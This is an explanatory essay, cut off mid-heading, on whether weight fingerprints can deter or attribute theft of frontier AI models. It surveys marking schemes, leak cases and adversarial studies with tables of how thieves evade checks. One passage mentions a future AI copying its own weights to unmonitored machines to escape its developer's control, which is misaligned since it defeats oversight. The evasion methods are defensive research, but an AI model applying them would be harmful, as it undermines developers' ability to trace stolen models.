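# Whether Weight Fingerprinting Can Deter or Attribute the Theft of Frontier AI Models

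## What is a weight fingerprint, and what would it have to show to identify a thief?

A weight fingerprint is a signal in an AI model's weights or behaviour that lets the developer recognise a copy of the model, or another model built from it. Researchers have worked on such signals since the late 2010s, mostly for use in copyright and licence disputes. Theft by an intelligence service or a company insider is a harder case, because the thief has strong reasons to hide the copy.

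Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. RAND, an American research institute that has studied how to protect them, says they encode a model's core capabilities. To produce text, a computer runs the words so far through many layers of multiplication by these numbers, which gives a probability for each possible next word. The software for this is mostly standard, so the part a rival lacks is the file of weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's account checks or usage limits, and can train it further. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and there is no reliable way to recover every copy.

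### Inserted marks, intrinsic fingerprints and per-copy marks

Researchers use "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. Some call a deliberately added signal a "watermark" and keep "fingerprint" for signals that are already there, while others use "watermark" only for hidden patterns in the text a model writes. The simplest convention is the one in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Xu, Yue and colleagues, which uses "fingerprint" for any signal that identifies the model itself, whether or not someone put it there, and keeps text watermarks separate.

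An inserted mark is a fingerprint that the developer adds on purpose. Suppose a developer trains a model to reply "Without a doubt" to the question "Which river did the clockmaker's goat prefer?" Other models will hardly ever give that answer, so a developer who gets it from a stranger's chatbot has grounds for suspicion. But one such reply could be a coincidence, or the accuser could have faked the evidence by trying thousands of questions on the chatbot first and keeping the ones whose answers supported the accusation.

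*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) presents a scheme to address both problems. The developer writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers. The developer then runs each question, together with both full lists, through a hash function, a standard cryptographic procedure whose output nobody can steer. The last byte of the result picks the answer. Next, the developer trains the model until it gives each chosen answer with a probability of at least 90%. To test a suspect model, the developer asks the ten questions and counts the matches. Two matches count as a pass. If an unmarked model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each chosen answer, it will pass about 4.5 times in 100,000. A marked model that nobody has tampered with will pass more than 99.99% of the time. Both figures assume that the ten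 questions are independent.

Intrinsic fingerprints need no such preparation, because ordinary training produces them. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) examines attention matrices, the blocks of weights a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Each layer has four. Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the numbers in each matrix spread, followed that spread from the first layer to the last, and compared the resulting curves between models. Most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B averaged 0.927, and Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. The group, which signs as the "Honest AGI Community", compared only twelve models in its main test, and correlations within the Qwen family alone ran as high as 0.9, so its conclusion should still be treated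 as an accusation.

A fingerprint has to measure descent, which is difficult because two models can look alike just from learning from similar text. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a fingerprint that goes back to the random numbers a model starts from before any training. To test whether it tracks descent, the researchers gave a model's true descendants and the descendants of an unrelated model the same further training, on children's stories in one run and on program code in another. The fingerprint still followed the lineage, while the older methods they compared mostly tracked the type of text. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related trade-off: fingerprints that compare weights can break when someone transforms the model, while fingerprints that compare its internal activity can rate unrelated models as similar.

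A per-copy mark is an inserted mark that differs from one copy to the next, so that a leaked copy points to its recipient. Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepMarks*, gave every user of a model a private code and wrote it into the weights by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \gamma \, \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{f}_j - \mathbf{X}\mathbf{w})$$

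Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the ordinary training error, $\mathbf{w}$ is the weights of a chosen layer (averaged and laid out as a list), $\mathbf{X}$ is a secret matrix, $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the code of user $j$, and $\gamma$ sets how much matching the code counts relative to accuracy. Training adjusts the weights until $\mathbf{X}\mathbf{w}$ is close to the user's code. When a copy turns up, the owner multiplies its weights by $\mathbf{X}$ and checks whose code the result matches. Several users might average their copies to blur the codes, so Chen and colleagues designed codes that still let the owner identify a limited number of colluders. The same idea works with secret questions and answers. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each company that hosts a model a copy with its own set.

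### What the checker needs to have in hand

These methods differ in the access they require. Russinovich and colleagues use a black-box check, which only involves sending queries to the suspect model and reading the answers, as any customer could. Yoon and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use a white-box check, which compares the weights themselves, so someone has to obtain the suspect's file. This was easy for Pangu because Huawei had published it. Some methods fall in between, such as *EverTracer* (2025), which relies on the probabilities that a model assigns to each word. Only some services show customers these probabilities.

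A black-box check requires only the ability to query the suspect model, which is easy to get when the model is a product on the open market but hard to get when it runs inside a ministry.

### Three questions that one match does not answer together

Attributing a stolen model requires at least three findings: whether the model is the developer's, which copy it is, and who took it.

Most of the research concerns whether a disputed model belongs to the developer who claims it. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general procedure, which involves an accuser, a suspect and a judge. Before any dispute, the accuser registers a set of test inputs and expected answers with a secure timestamp. The judge later runs the inputs through both models and checks whether each model's share of expected answers meets a threshold fixed in advance.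 If both models pass and the accuser's timestamp is earlier than the suspect's, the judge accepts that the suspect's model derives from the accuser's. The procedure does not examine how the suspect obtained the model.

A developer can learn which copy leaked only if it marked each copy differently before the theft. Even then, the mark identifies where the leaked copy was held, but not who leaked it. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a strong language model of unknown origin, called miqu, to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Some users guessed that the French company Mistral had leaked it on purpose, others that an employee or a customer had. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked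 version of an old model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* adds that Mistral had based the model on Meta's Llama 2.

Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led the company to the customer. Even if it did, a mark unique to that customer's copy would have been the same if a hacker had broken into the customer's servers, or if someone at Mistral had taken the file before delivery. Identifying the employee required other evidence, such as access records or a confession.

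### Where the deterrence claim comes from

Researchers first turned to proof of ownership as a deterrent because preventing theft looked hopeless. The early work concerned extraction, in which a customer sends a model many queries and trains an imitation on the answers. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the service give each client wrong answers to under 0.5% of queries. An imitation trained on those answers learns the errors too. The errors depend on which queries a client sent, so the owner can later show both that the model is an imitation and which account obtained the answers used to train it.

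Later that year Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, tested how serious extraction was by attacking five image classifiers of their own. The imitations reached between 75% and 97% of the originals' accuracy. The team then built a filter that caught up to 99% of the attacker's queries, because the attacker was sending pictures unlike those the model was meant for. An attacker with more suitable pictures would look like any other customer, so they concluded that a strong but realistic adversary could extract such models undetected. They recommended more study of watermarks and fingerprints, which cannot stop extraction but can "reduce the incentive" for it by exposing large-scale use of the extracted model. By 2023 Liu and colleagues were calling such mechanisms "powerful deterrents". In slides for the talk on their paper, *False Claims Against Model Ownership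 Resolution*, Szyller reasoned that preventing or detecting theft appears infeasible against strong adversaries, which leaves deterrence.

None of these papers measured whether anyone was deterred from stealing a model. The deterrent effect is inferred from the thief's incentives, which depend on what the thief wants. Liu and colleagues assume a thief who deploys the model for profit. Szyller and colleagues explicitly exclude an adversary who keeps the imitation model for private use. They compare this limit to media watermarking, where the owner must also obtain the allegedly stolen film or song before proving anything.

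The debate has since shifted from imitated models to stolen weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stealing a model's weights from imitating the model through queries, and calls forensic watermarks an effective and cheap defence.

### Stolen weights and distilled answers

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. In query distillation, the copier gets those outputs through a company's public service and never holds the weights. Most recent headlines about "stolen" AI refer to query distillation. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, warned that China-based companies were doing this to American frontier models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the method as capturing outputs to train a different model.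 According to *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026), the agencies pointed to six firms, and the targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

A query distiller trains a model with its own weights, so a white-box comparison with the original will find no inherited numbers. The new model is also unlikely to have learned the fingerprinted answer to a secret question that the distiller never asked. But the developer can investigate the distiller's accounts, payments and query logs. A copy made from stolen weights carries every fingerprint the original had, at least at first, but the thief can use it for years without sending the developer a single query.

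A thief with the weights can also run the stolen model in private and distil it into a new one, with no account for anyone to trace. This is one form of laundering, which means changing or retraining a stolen model so that fingerprint checks fail.

### Four kinds of thief

A state service that steals weights for its government may want the model for military planning, hacking or the country's own AI programme, none of which requires a public product. AI companies are recruiting from US intelligence to counter this threat, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). They may need the help, because security reviews rate OpenAI's and Anthropic's protection as adequate against criminals but not against states, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

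An insider acting alone already has access to the weights, or can get it without a break-in. Russinovich and colleagues put people with privileged access to weights first among the threats they list. The motive may be money, a grievance, a belief that the model should be free, or enthusiasm, as with miqu. Such a person usually lives within reach of courts in the employer's country and has a career to lose. The insider may post the copy for anyone to download or keep it on a disk.

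An insider recruited by a state has the same access, plus the support of an intelligence service that can supply money, technical help and perhaps a way out of the country. The service receives the copy and may keep it as hidden as if hackers had stolen it. But the employee still works at the company, so the two culprits have quite different things to fear.

The thief in most of the ownership literature is a commercial copier, who wants a product and therefore has to show the model to customers. Xu and colleagues give a mild, academic example from 2024, in which the team behind a model called Llama3-V released it without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the openly licensed model it came from. After public scrutiny, the team admitted this and withdrew the model. Those weights were already public, and the team's offence was ignoring the licence. A company that bought stolen frontier weights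 would have far more to hide, but it would still have to show the model to customers.

### Four links between a theft and a consequence

For a fingerprint to have consequences for the thief, four things have to happen in turn. First, the stolen model, or one derived from it, has to become available to someone able to check it. Second, the fingerprint has to survive whatever the thief did to the model. Third, the match, combined with any other evidence, has to lead to a named person, organisation or state. Fourth, somebody has to respond with a prosecution, a dismissal, a lawsuit, sanctions or at least a damaging public accusation.

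Each link depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply:

$$p = p_{\text{surface}} \times p_{\text{survive}} \times p_{\text{identify}} \times p_{\text{respond}}$$

where each factor is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. With invented numbers, if every factor is one half, $p$ is one in sixteen. If the model never surfaces, $p$ is zero however good the fingerprint. A thief who weighs the matter coldly will hold back when $p$ times the expected penalty exceeds what the model is worth to them. The values differ from thief to thief. A commercial copier can hardly avoid surfacing, and a state service may never need to. An insider may dread a prison sentence that means nothing to the service receiving the file.

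Attribution and deterrence also depend on the chain differently. To attribute a theft, investigators need the model to surface, the signal to survive and the evidence to identify a culprit, whether or not the thief expected this. Deterrence requires the response as well, and it depends on the thief's own estimate of $p$ before the theft, which may be quite wrong.

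## Would stolen frontier weights ever surface where they could be checked?

Whether a stolen model surfaces depends mostly on why the thief wants it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes two main attractions. The thief gets the model's abilities without doing the research behind them, which could wipe out years of a rival's lead. The thief can also remove the safeguards, many of which are built into the weights, and pass on an unrestricted version. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such a thief would also escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage AI companies to deploy their models safely. Only passing the model on requires giving anyone outside the thief's circle access to it.

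### Five uses of a stolen model

A state agency that wanted a stolen model for hacking or intelligence analysis could install it on its own machines, train away its refusals and limit its use to a small staff with security clearances. The agency's targets might see the results, such as a convincing email or malicious code, but they would have no obvious way to query the model.

An AI lab could use a stolen model to write code, plan experiments or generate training data and still keep it largely private, although some of its staff would know about it. If the lab trained a later product on the stolen model's output, that product might carry traces of the model, but the original developer still could not query the stolen copy.

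If the thief sells public access to the model, anyone who opens an account can run a black-box check, including the developer under another name. The weights stay on the operator's servers, so a white-box check would require the operator's cooperation or a court order. An open release allows both checks because anyone can download the weights, compare them with the originals and, with enough chips, run the model.

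Whether resold weights could be checked is harder to predict. A buyer would want proof that the file is what the seller claims, so an investigator posing as a buyer might get to send some queries or examine part of the file. After the sale, the chance to check the weights depends on what the buyer does with them.

| Use of the stolen weights | Who can query the copy | Who can inspect the weights | What the developer can check |
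|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking or intelligence work | Agency staff | Agency staff who run the system | Nothing, unless someone gets inside |
| Research or training data in a lab | Lab staff | Lab staff with access to the file | Nothing directly, though a later product may carry traces |
| Paid public service | Any customer | The operator | Answers, through a black-box check |
| Open release | Anyone with enough chips to run it | Anyone | Answers and weights |
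| Resale | Seller, buyer and perhaps prospective buyers | Seller and buyer | Nothing, unless an investigator poses as a buyer or the buyer goes public |

Most fingerprinting research assumes that the thief sells public access to the stolen model. Xiong, Wu and colleagues write in *iSeal* (2026) that thieves often obtain models through leaks or break-ins and then "deploy model copies as public APIs for profit" (interfaces through which customers' software sends queries). They envisage a lawsuit involving an owner, a thief, a judge and an authority that registers models. The thief holds the weights and can tamper with every answer, while the judge can only query the public service. Under those conditions, their method recognised all twelve models they tested, against more than ten kinds of attack.

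That is a demanding test of whether a fingerprint survives, because the thief actively resists the check while it runs. But every trial begins with the judge already able to query the stolen copy, so the perfect score is evidence about $p_{\text{survive}}$, not $p_{\text{surface}}$. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise places these techniques among tools for studying how models spread "in the wild", which would exclude a model kept inside an intelligence agency.

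### Why a state would keep its copy hidden

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee briefly discusses what a state would gain from a theft. Banerjee calls the post hastily written, and it offers no data, but it directly addresses whether a thief would go public.

Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not profit from selling access to a stolen OpenAI model, because it has too few AI chips and would lack OpenAI's economies of scale. The exception would be an unreleased model that offered better value than anything on the market. Even then, Banerjee expects the robbed company to release its best model and undercut the thief, though bureaucracy might delay this.

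The weights also wouldn't reveal much about how to build the next model. They expose the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) but few of the developer's training methods. If the developer trained the model on internal documents, the thief might learn some of those methods by prompting it. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's secrets as well.

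The remaining uses need no customers. Once the safeguards are removed, a state could use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, and imagines a GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's researchers five times as productive. A country that was behind could steal it, run it internally and catch up much faster.

By contrast, if a state released the model or sold access to it, the developer could easily find out whose model it was. Banerjee suggests inserting a mark by training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. The world would then learn that the state had stolen a frontier model from the United States, and Banerjee expects this to harm the state diplomatically. Publication would also alert a developer that had not noticed the theft. Banerjee notes that AI companies would tighten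 security after a theft, so an attacker might have only one chance.

One reader replied that the first two points are really reasons not to steal. The reader doubted that a model could recite its own training methods, since those are unlikely to be in its training data. But the reader thought the weights might reveal more about the architecture, and perhaps some of the training data, than Banerjee allows. If so, a state has another reason to steal the weights, which it can study in private. The reader did not address the point about exposure.

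Banerjee's case is convincing for a state like Russia but weaker for China. A large Chinese AI company already has chips, customers and a working service, so it could put a stolen model behind its existing product. It would still risk being caught by a passphrase check and losing its reputation and foreign customers. A cautious company might prefer to use the stolen model internally and sell something else.

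Banerjee's point about exposure also conflates discovering that a model was stolen with discovering who stole it. A passphrase can show that a model on the internet is OpenAI's. If a government-backed company is selling access under its own name, everyone also knows who is running the model. If an anonymous account uploaded the file, the developer learns that its model was stolen but not who stole it, and there may be no diplomatic consequences.

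If states have little to gain from publishing stolen weights, making publication risky gives them little reason not to steal a model and use it quietly. A fingerprint might still dissuade a government from releasing a stolen model out of spite or to ruin an American company's sales, which would be useful because nobody can recall a dangerous model from the internet.

The thieves most likely to publish are people who want everyone to have the model. Banerjee mentions activists who believe AI should be open, but thinks it very unlikely that they could break into a frontier lab. An insider with the same motive would not need to break in. Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief, since a future AI might copy its own weights to unmonitored machines to escape its developer's control. The AI would have as much reason to hide that copy as a state would have to hide a stolen one.

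A thief may not need to hide a stolen model for long, either. Banerjee points out that a stolen model is worth less if models that anyone can download are only a couple of months behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a wider gap of somewhat less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Both figures are shorter than the "years" of advantage in *AI Security Priorities*, though stealing unreleased models and the accompanying research secrets could be worth more than a comparison of public models suggests. If the advantage lasts about a year, a fingerprint match in the third year would help investigators, but the thief would already have had most of the benefit.

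### How much computing power hidden use takes

According to RAND (2024), a thief needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run stolen weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and notes that a thief might infer it from how the weights are laid out. It estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words, would therefore cost less than $5,000, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

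These are 2024 figures, and running the model would probably cost more per token in a small secret installation than in a large commercial data centre. The installation would also need enough memory to hold the whole model, and RAND puts frontier models in the terabytes. On chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 chips just to store the weights, and an eight-terabyte model needs 100. Most individuals could not afford even 13 such chips, though an intelligence service could afford 100.

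A shortage of chips mainly limits uses that need to run the model at scale. A hacking team can get a lot out of one running copy, but a country that hopes to multiply the output of its AI researchers would want thousands of copies working at once, each writing code and running experiments that need additional chips. If it has few chips to spare, it will get only part of the speed-up in Banerjee's example. A public service also needs many chips, because it has to answer every customer promptly.

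A shortage of chips makes a stolen model less useful but no easier to detect. A state that has to ration chips will probably keep small, secret uses of the model and first drop any public service, which is the use that fingerprint researchers can test most easily. A thief who rents chips is an exception, because renting leaves records with the chips' owner.

### The thefts and leaks on record

The best-known leak of a leading model surfaced quickly. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights for download on the message board 4chan. Sites that host such files can take them down, but anyone who has already downloaded them can post them again.

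The leaked LLaMA weights were recognisable without a fingerprint because the files carried the model's name and every researcher with approved access had a copy to compare them with. It was unclear who had posted them. If all those researchers had received identical files, nothing in the leaked weights could distinguish one recipient from another. A different mark in each copy might have pointed to one of them.

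In 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, possibly two, and cited press reports on LLaMA and Mistral's miqu. Mistral said a customer's employee leaked miqu, and Meta had already given LLaMA to many people outside the company before it leaked. Neither leak is known to have involved hackers or spies breaking in to take the weights.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no thefts of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, though leading AI companies had suffered other break-ins, including one into Microsoft's email systems. No confirmed theft of frontier weights appears to have become public between then and early December 2026. The American agencies' September 2026 warning, which Townsend reported, was about distillation.

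At least one unconfirmed claim has appeared. By November 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, was offering in *numbat* what they described as an unfinished Anthropic model. The upload's description gives it about 14 trillion parameters (individual weights), stored in 772 files totaling 7.7 terabytes, but lists only the first file and promises the rest. Hugging Face's counter shows 6.8 trillion parameters. The two figures could be compatible, because the stated format packs two small numbers into each byte and the counter may be counting bytes. As evidence, burner22 points to a codename from an earlier leak of Anthropic's source code and to the files' internal consistency, both of which a patient forger could supply.

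The claim is still a useful test of what a fingerprint could do. Secret questions are useless here because nobody can run a model from one of its 772 files. Anthropic could settle the matter for itself without a fingerprint by comparing the file with its own saved versions, but outsiders have no original and would have to take the company's word. According to the description, the copy was also made before initial training ended, and so before any of the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Secret questions and answers added only in that later stage would be missing from such a copy, but any intrinsic fingerprint that had already formed would be present. A mark added just before release would therefore come too late to protect Banerjee's most valuable target, the model that nobody outside the company has seen yet.

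The public record is a poor guide to how often theft happens. The LLaMA and miqu leaks are publicly known because someone posted the files. A state that copied a model in 2024 and kept it on its own machines would have left nothing for the public to find, and the company might not have noticed or might have stayed silent. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore consistent with either no thefts or several successful ones.

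### Reaching a copy that stays hidden

Investigators might still get to a hidden copy through a defector, a spy, a seized computer or a cloud provider. The evidence a fingerprint adds depends on how much of the model they can access.

A defector may bring only testimony, for example that colleagues were using an American model and had orders not to mention it. A fingerprint doesn't help then, because there are no weights to test. If the defector brings the weights, the developer can compare them directly with the original. An unaltered copy will match exactly, and light retraining changes most of the numbers only slightly, so a direct comparison should still be enough. A fingerprint becomes useful if the thief has rearranged the weights to defeat direct comparison, or if the developer does not want to give its own weights to the checker, such as a foreign police force or a court's expert.

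The same is true of a seized computer, provided investigators can get past any encryption. If a developer keeps the model in its own data centre and at two outside hosting companies, investigators could use a different mark in each copy to decide whose access logs to read first, which they could not do by comparing the weights with a single original.

A spy's access could range from a glimpse of the model's output to control of the machine it runs on. Intercepted output is unlikely to reveal an inserted mark, because the thief's staff have no reason to ask the secret questions. Someone who can copy the whole file is in the defector's position. An inserted mark is most useful when an agent can query the model but cannot carry out several terabytes of data. Ten short questions of the kind Russinovich and colleagues use might then be enough, but they would leave ten very odd entries in the system's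 logs, which could endanger the agent and reveal the questions. An agent with that access may also be able to read the staff's messages about where the model came from, which would be better evidence of the theft than any fingerprint.

If the thief uses the stolen model as a hacking agent, its targets may also be able to identify it. Such an agent reads files on the computers it breaks into, so a defender could put a secret question in a decoy file and watch whether the agent writes the trained answer somewhere the defender can see. This would be a crude black-box check that requires no access to the thief's own machines. It is unlikely to work. The agent might ignore the question, or its operators might filter what it reads. The developer would also risk exposing its secret questions by leaving them on computers that it expects hackers to search.

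Cloud providers can see who rented which chips, for how long, and who paid. These records don't contain a fingerprint, and many honest customers rent enough chips to run a very large model, so the records alone can't show that a customer is running stolen weights. They could support a suspicion investigators already have, or lead them to a stored file. A provider with the legal right and technical means to read that file could then run a white-box check, and a fingerprint that tolerates some retraining would catch copies that an exact comparison would miss. But a state that runs the stolen model in its own data centre leaves no rental records.

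## Do fingerprints survive a thief who tries to hide them?

Once someone can query or inspect a stolen copy, the fingerprint still has to work after the thief has changed the model. Researchers usually test this by changing a model in ways that an honest user might. They fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data) or quantize it (store the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper machines). They may also prune some of the weights or merge the model with another. A fingerprint that survives all these changes will identify a careless thief's copy, but it might fail if the thief has read the paper describing it and wants to defeat it.

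### Ten schemes against a determined thief

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (September 2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked ten published fingerprinting schemes as a thief trying to hide the fingerprints would. Nasery had led the design of one of them, Perinucleus.

In the experiments, the thief holds the weights and sells access to the model, while the developer can only send queries. The thief knows how the scheme works and could make similar fingerprints, but doesn't know the random choices behind the developer's own questions and answers. The thief also has no other model as good, or there would be little reason to steal this one. To succeed, the thief must give customers useful answers while making the developer's checks fail.

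The evasion rate is the share of fingerprint queries that fail to verify. To measure how much evasion degraded the model, Nasery and colleagues compared its accuracy with and without the countermeasures on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and TriviaQA (short factual questions). They used Llama and Qwen models with roughly one billion and eight billion parameters.

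Researchers have found four weaknesses in fingerprinting schemes that a thief can exploit. Many schemes check for a memorised answer word for word, so a thief can avoid a match by changing the wording. Memorising an answer also makes the model far more certain of it than of its ordinary answers, so the thief can change only the answers that look suspicious. Some schemes use questions found by an automated search, which look like gibberish, so a filter can refuse them. Others leave a statistical pattern in the model's wording that also appears in ordinary answers, where the thief can learn it.

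| Scheme | Main weakness the attack used | Headline evasion rate | Evasion rate when the developer accepts looser matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Memorised answers | 100% | 100% |
| Chain & Hash | Memorised answers | 100% | 95% |
| Perinucleus | Memorised answers | 100% | 100% |
| ImF | Memorised answers | 100% | 100% |
| FPEdit | Memorised answers | 100% | About 90% |
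| EditMF | Memorised answers | 94% | About 95% on Qwen, 70% on Llama |
| MergePrint | Odd questions | 100% | Does not apply |
| RoFL | Odd questions | 100% | Does not apply |
| ProFLingo | Odd questions | 100% | Does not apply |
| DSWatermark | Statistical pattern | 65% | Does not apply |

The attacks reduced the stolen model's performance only slightly. Filtering out odd questions had almost no effect on its benchmark accuracy, and the other attacks mostly lowered it by 5% to 10%.

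The abstract overstates these results by describing a complete bypass of all ten schemes. Evasion was total for at most eight. Those eight include Chain & Hash and FPEdit, for which evasion is total only if the developer requires the reply to begin with the expected answer. A developer who searches the whole reply will still find some matches.

A model can still be identified at a high evasion rate, because the developer may need only a few questions to succeed. The model in the Chain & Hash experiment was trained on 128 fingerprint questions, so about six still worked at 95% evasion. If an unrelated model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each expected answer, as in the example from Russinovich and colleagues, it would match six or more of the 128 less than once in 100 million tries. Looser matching makes coincidences more likely, but even at one in a hundred per question, six or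 more matches would occur by chance only about once in 500 tries. A developer with only ten questions, each with a 5% chance of getting through, would get the two matches needed for a pass only about 9% of the time.

EditMF also looks better than its 94% suggests. It teaches the model invented facts, such as the name of the hero in a made-up novel by a made-up author. Of the 16 marks in the model, one or two still work on Qwen and about five on Llama, and an unrelated model is very unlikely to guess even one of those names. FPEdit is less convincing because one of its marks pairs "ML CONFERENCE" with "NeurIPS", a real conference that an unmarked model could easily name.

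DSWatermark trains the model to favour certain word sequences when it answers questions on one subject, such as medicine. After the attack, 35 of 100 answers still passed a test for these sequences, which unmarked text should pass about once in 100 times. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could combine evidence from several answers, but add that the thief might work out the subject and block questions about it. They consider DSWatermark more secure than schemes that rely on memorised answers.

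If designers train the marks in more weakly, so that the model's certainty doesn't give them away, ordinary fine-tuning erases them more easily. A thief who never finds a mark can therefore still remove it by accident.

These countermeasures all operate while the stolen model answers questions, without changing its weights. If investigators later obtain the weights, they can run the model without the thief's software and ask the same secret questions. A thief who worries about a police raid or a defector therefore has to alter the weights as well.

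### What the designers' own tests cover

Tests of the same fingerprinting method can give very different results, even without a determined opponent. Russinovich and colleagues report that Chain & Hash marks survive fine-tuning on unrelated data (ICLR 2026). But when Zhenhua Xu, Meng Han and Wenpeng Xing fine-tuned four marked models for *EverTracer*, using public datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples, every Chain & Hash mark vanished. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that none of the marks survived in eight of nine cases and 10% survived in the ninth.

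These two retests should probably count as one, since Xu and Han worked on both and several of the Chain & Hash figures are identical. They were also testing a competitor's method against their own, and a fingerprint's durability depends on how it is trained into the model. Still, a developer should hesitate to rely on Chain & Hash after fine-tuning until someone with no fingerprinting method of their own has repeated the experiment.

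Perinucleus is meant to reduce the risk of erasure by using answers that are unlikely but still make sense. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reports that adding 24,576 marks to an eight-billion-parameter model did not noticeably harm it, and that the marks persisted through standard fine-tuning. Having many marks lets the developer use fresh questions for each check, but it did not help in the later attack, in which none of the tested marks passed verification. It may even make the scheme easier to detect. Nasery and colleagues examined a model with 4,096 Perinucleus marks and found that some of the secret answers appeared unusually often in its ordinary writing.

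*EverTracer* uses ordinary news items instead of secret answers. The developer trains the model on 100 of these items and later checks whether a suspect model assigns them higher probability than slightly altered versions. The developer uses a second model, trained on similar news, to estimate how large a difference to expect by chance. After fine-tuning, the check recognised between 15% and 98% of the items, depending on the model and the data, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen items. Even 15% is some evidence, since it is three times the error rate. Pruning reduced recognition to between 13% and 72%.

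Xu, Han and Xing describe their thief as adaptive, but they also say that attacks designed to erase memorised text still need systematic study. A simpler defence for the thief is to hide the word probabilities that the check needs.

KinGuard takes this approach further. It trains the model on over 300 short texts about six invented members of two families. To check a suspect model, it supplies the first half of each text and measures how closely the model's continuation resembles the real second half. This removes two of the weaknesses in the table, the fixed answer and the odd question.

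After fine-tuning, KinGuard scored between 62% and 100%. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen family text scores higher than a randomly chosen control text, so guessing gives 50%. A model without the fingerprint scored 55%, which makes the 62% result weak. Xu and colleagues print these figures beside the detection rates of rival schemes, which are a different measure, and this makes KinGuard look better by comparison. They also tested KinGuard against altered questions and merging, but not against an attack designed to defeat it.

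Research since September 2025 has not settled on a tougher standard for testing fingerprints. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its marks survive quantization and fine-tuning on two public datasets, a choice that follows earlier papers, including the one on Chain & Hash. Xiong and colleagues reported a more promising result for *iSeal*, a perfect score against a thief who tampers with the model's answers, but *iSeal* also needs testing by people trying to defeat it.

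### How much the thief knows

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures how evasion depends on what the thief knows. Its method, LLMPrint, uses an intrinsic fingerprint, which a developer can extract from a finished model. An automated search finds prompts for which the model is only slightly more likely to output one word, such as "cat", than a related one, such as "dog". The developer records which word the model favours on 300 such prompts and compares the results with the suspect model's.

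LLMPrint works well on ordinary variants. Hu and colleagues collected 693 fine-tuned or quantized versions of five base models from Hugging Face. Using only the suspect models' answers, they recognised between 81% and 98% of each base model's descendants and wrongly matched at most 1.5% of unrelated models. Most of the descendants they missed had lost much of their ability. LLMPrint also held up reasonably well against a filter for odd questions, which let through 81% of its prompts. But the filter was lenient, since it was set to pass 99.9% of ordinary exam questions.

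The team then retrained descendants of Llama-3-8B that LLMPrint had correctly recognised, this time with the aim of escaping it:

| What the thief knows | Share of models LLMPrint still recognised |
|---|---|
| The secret prompts and word pairs | 0% |
| The method and its settings, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
| Only the general idea | 96.7% |

LLMPrint is robust only against a thief who has little information, although Hu and colleagues conclude that it is strongly robust under attack. The middle row is closest to the assumption Nasery's team made, that the design is public and the keys are secret. In that row, five out of six models escaped detection. Hu and colleagues consider this thief unrealistically well informed, because the thief also knows the wording that begins every prompt. But they have published that wording with their code, so a developer who used LLMPrint as released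 would face this thief. Keeping the design secret might help, but it would make the fingerprint less credible.

Without access to a model's output probabilities, LLMPrint sends each of its 300 prompts 100 times, or 30,000 queries in all. A thief watching for checks might notice a customer who keeps asking for a random word.

### Why checking the weights is harder to evade

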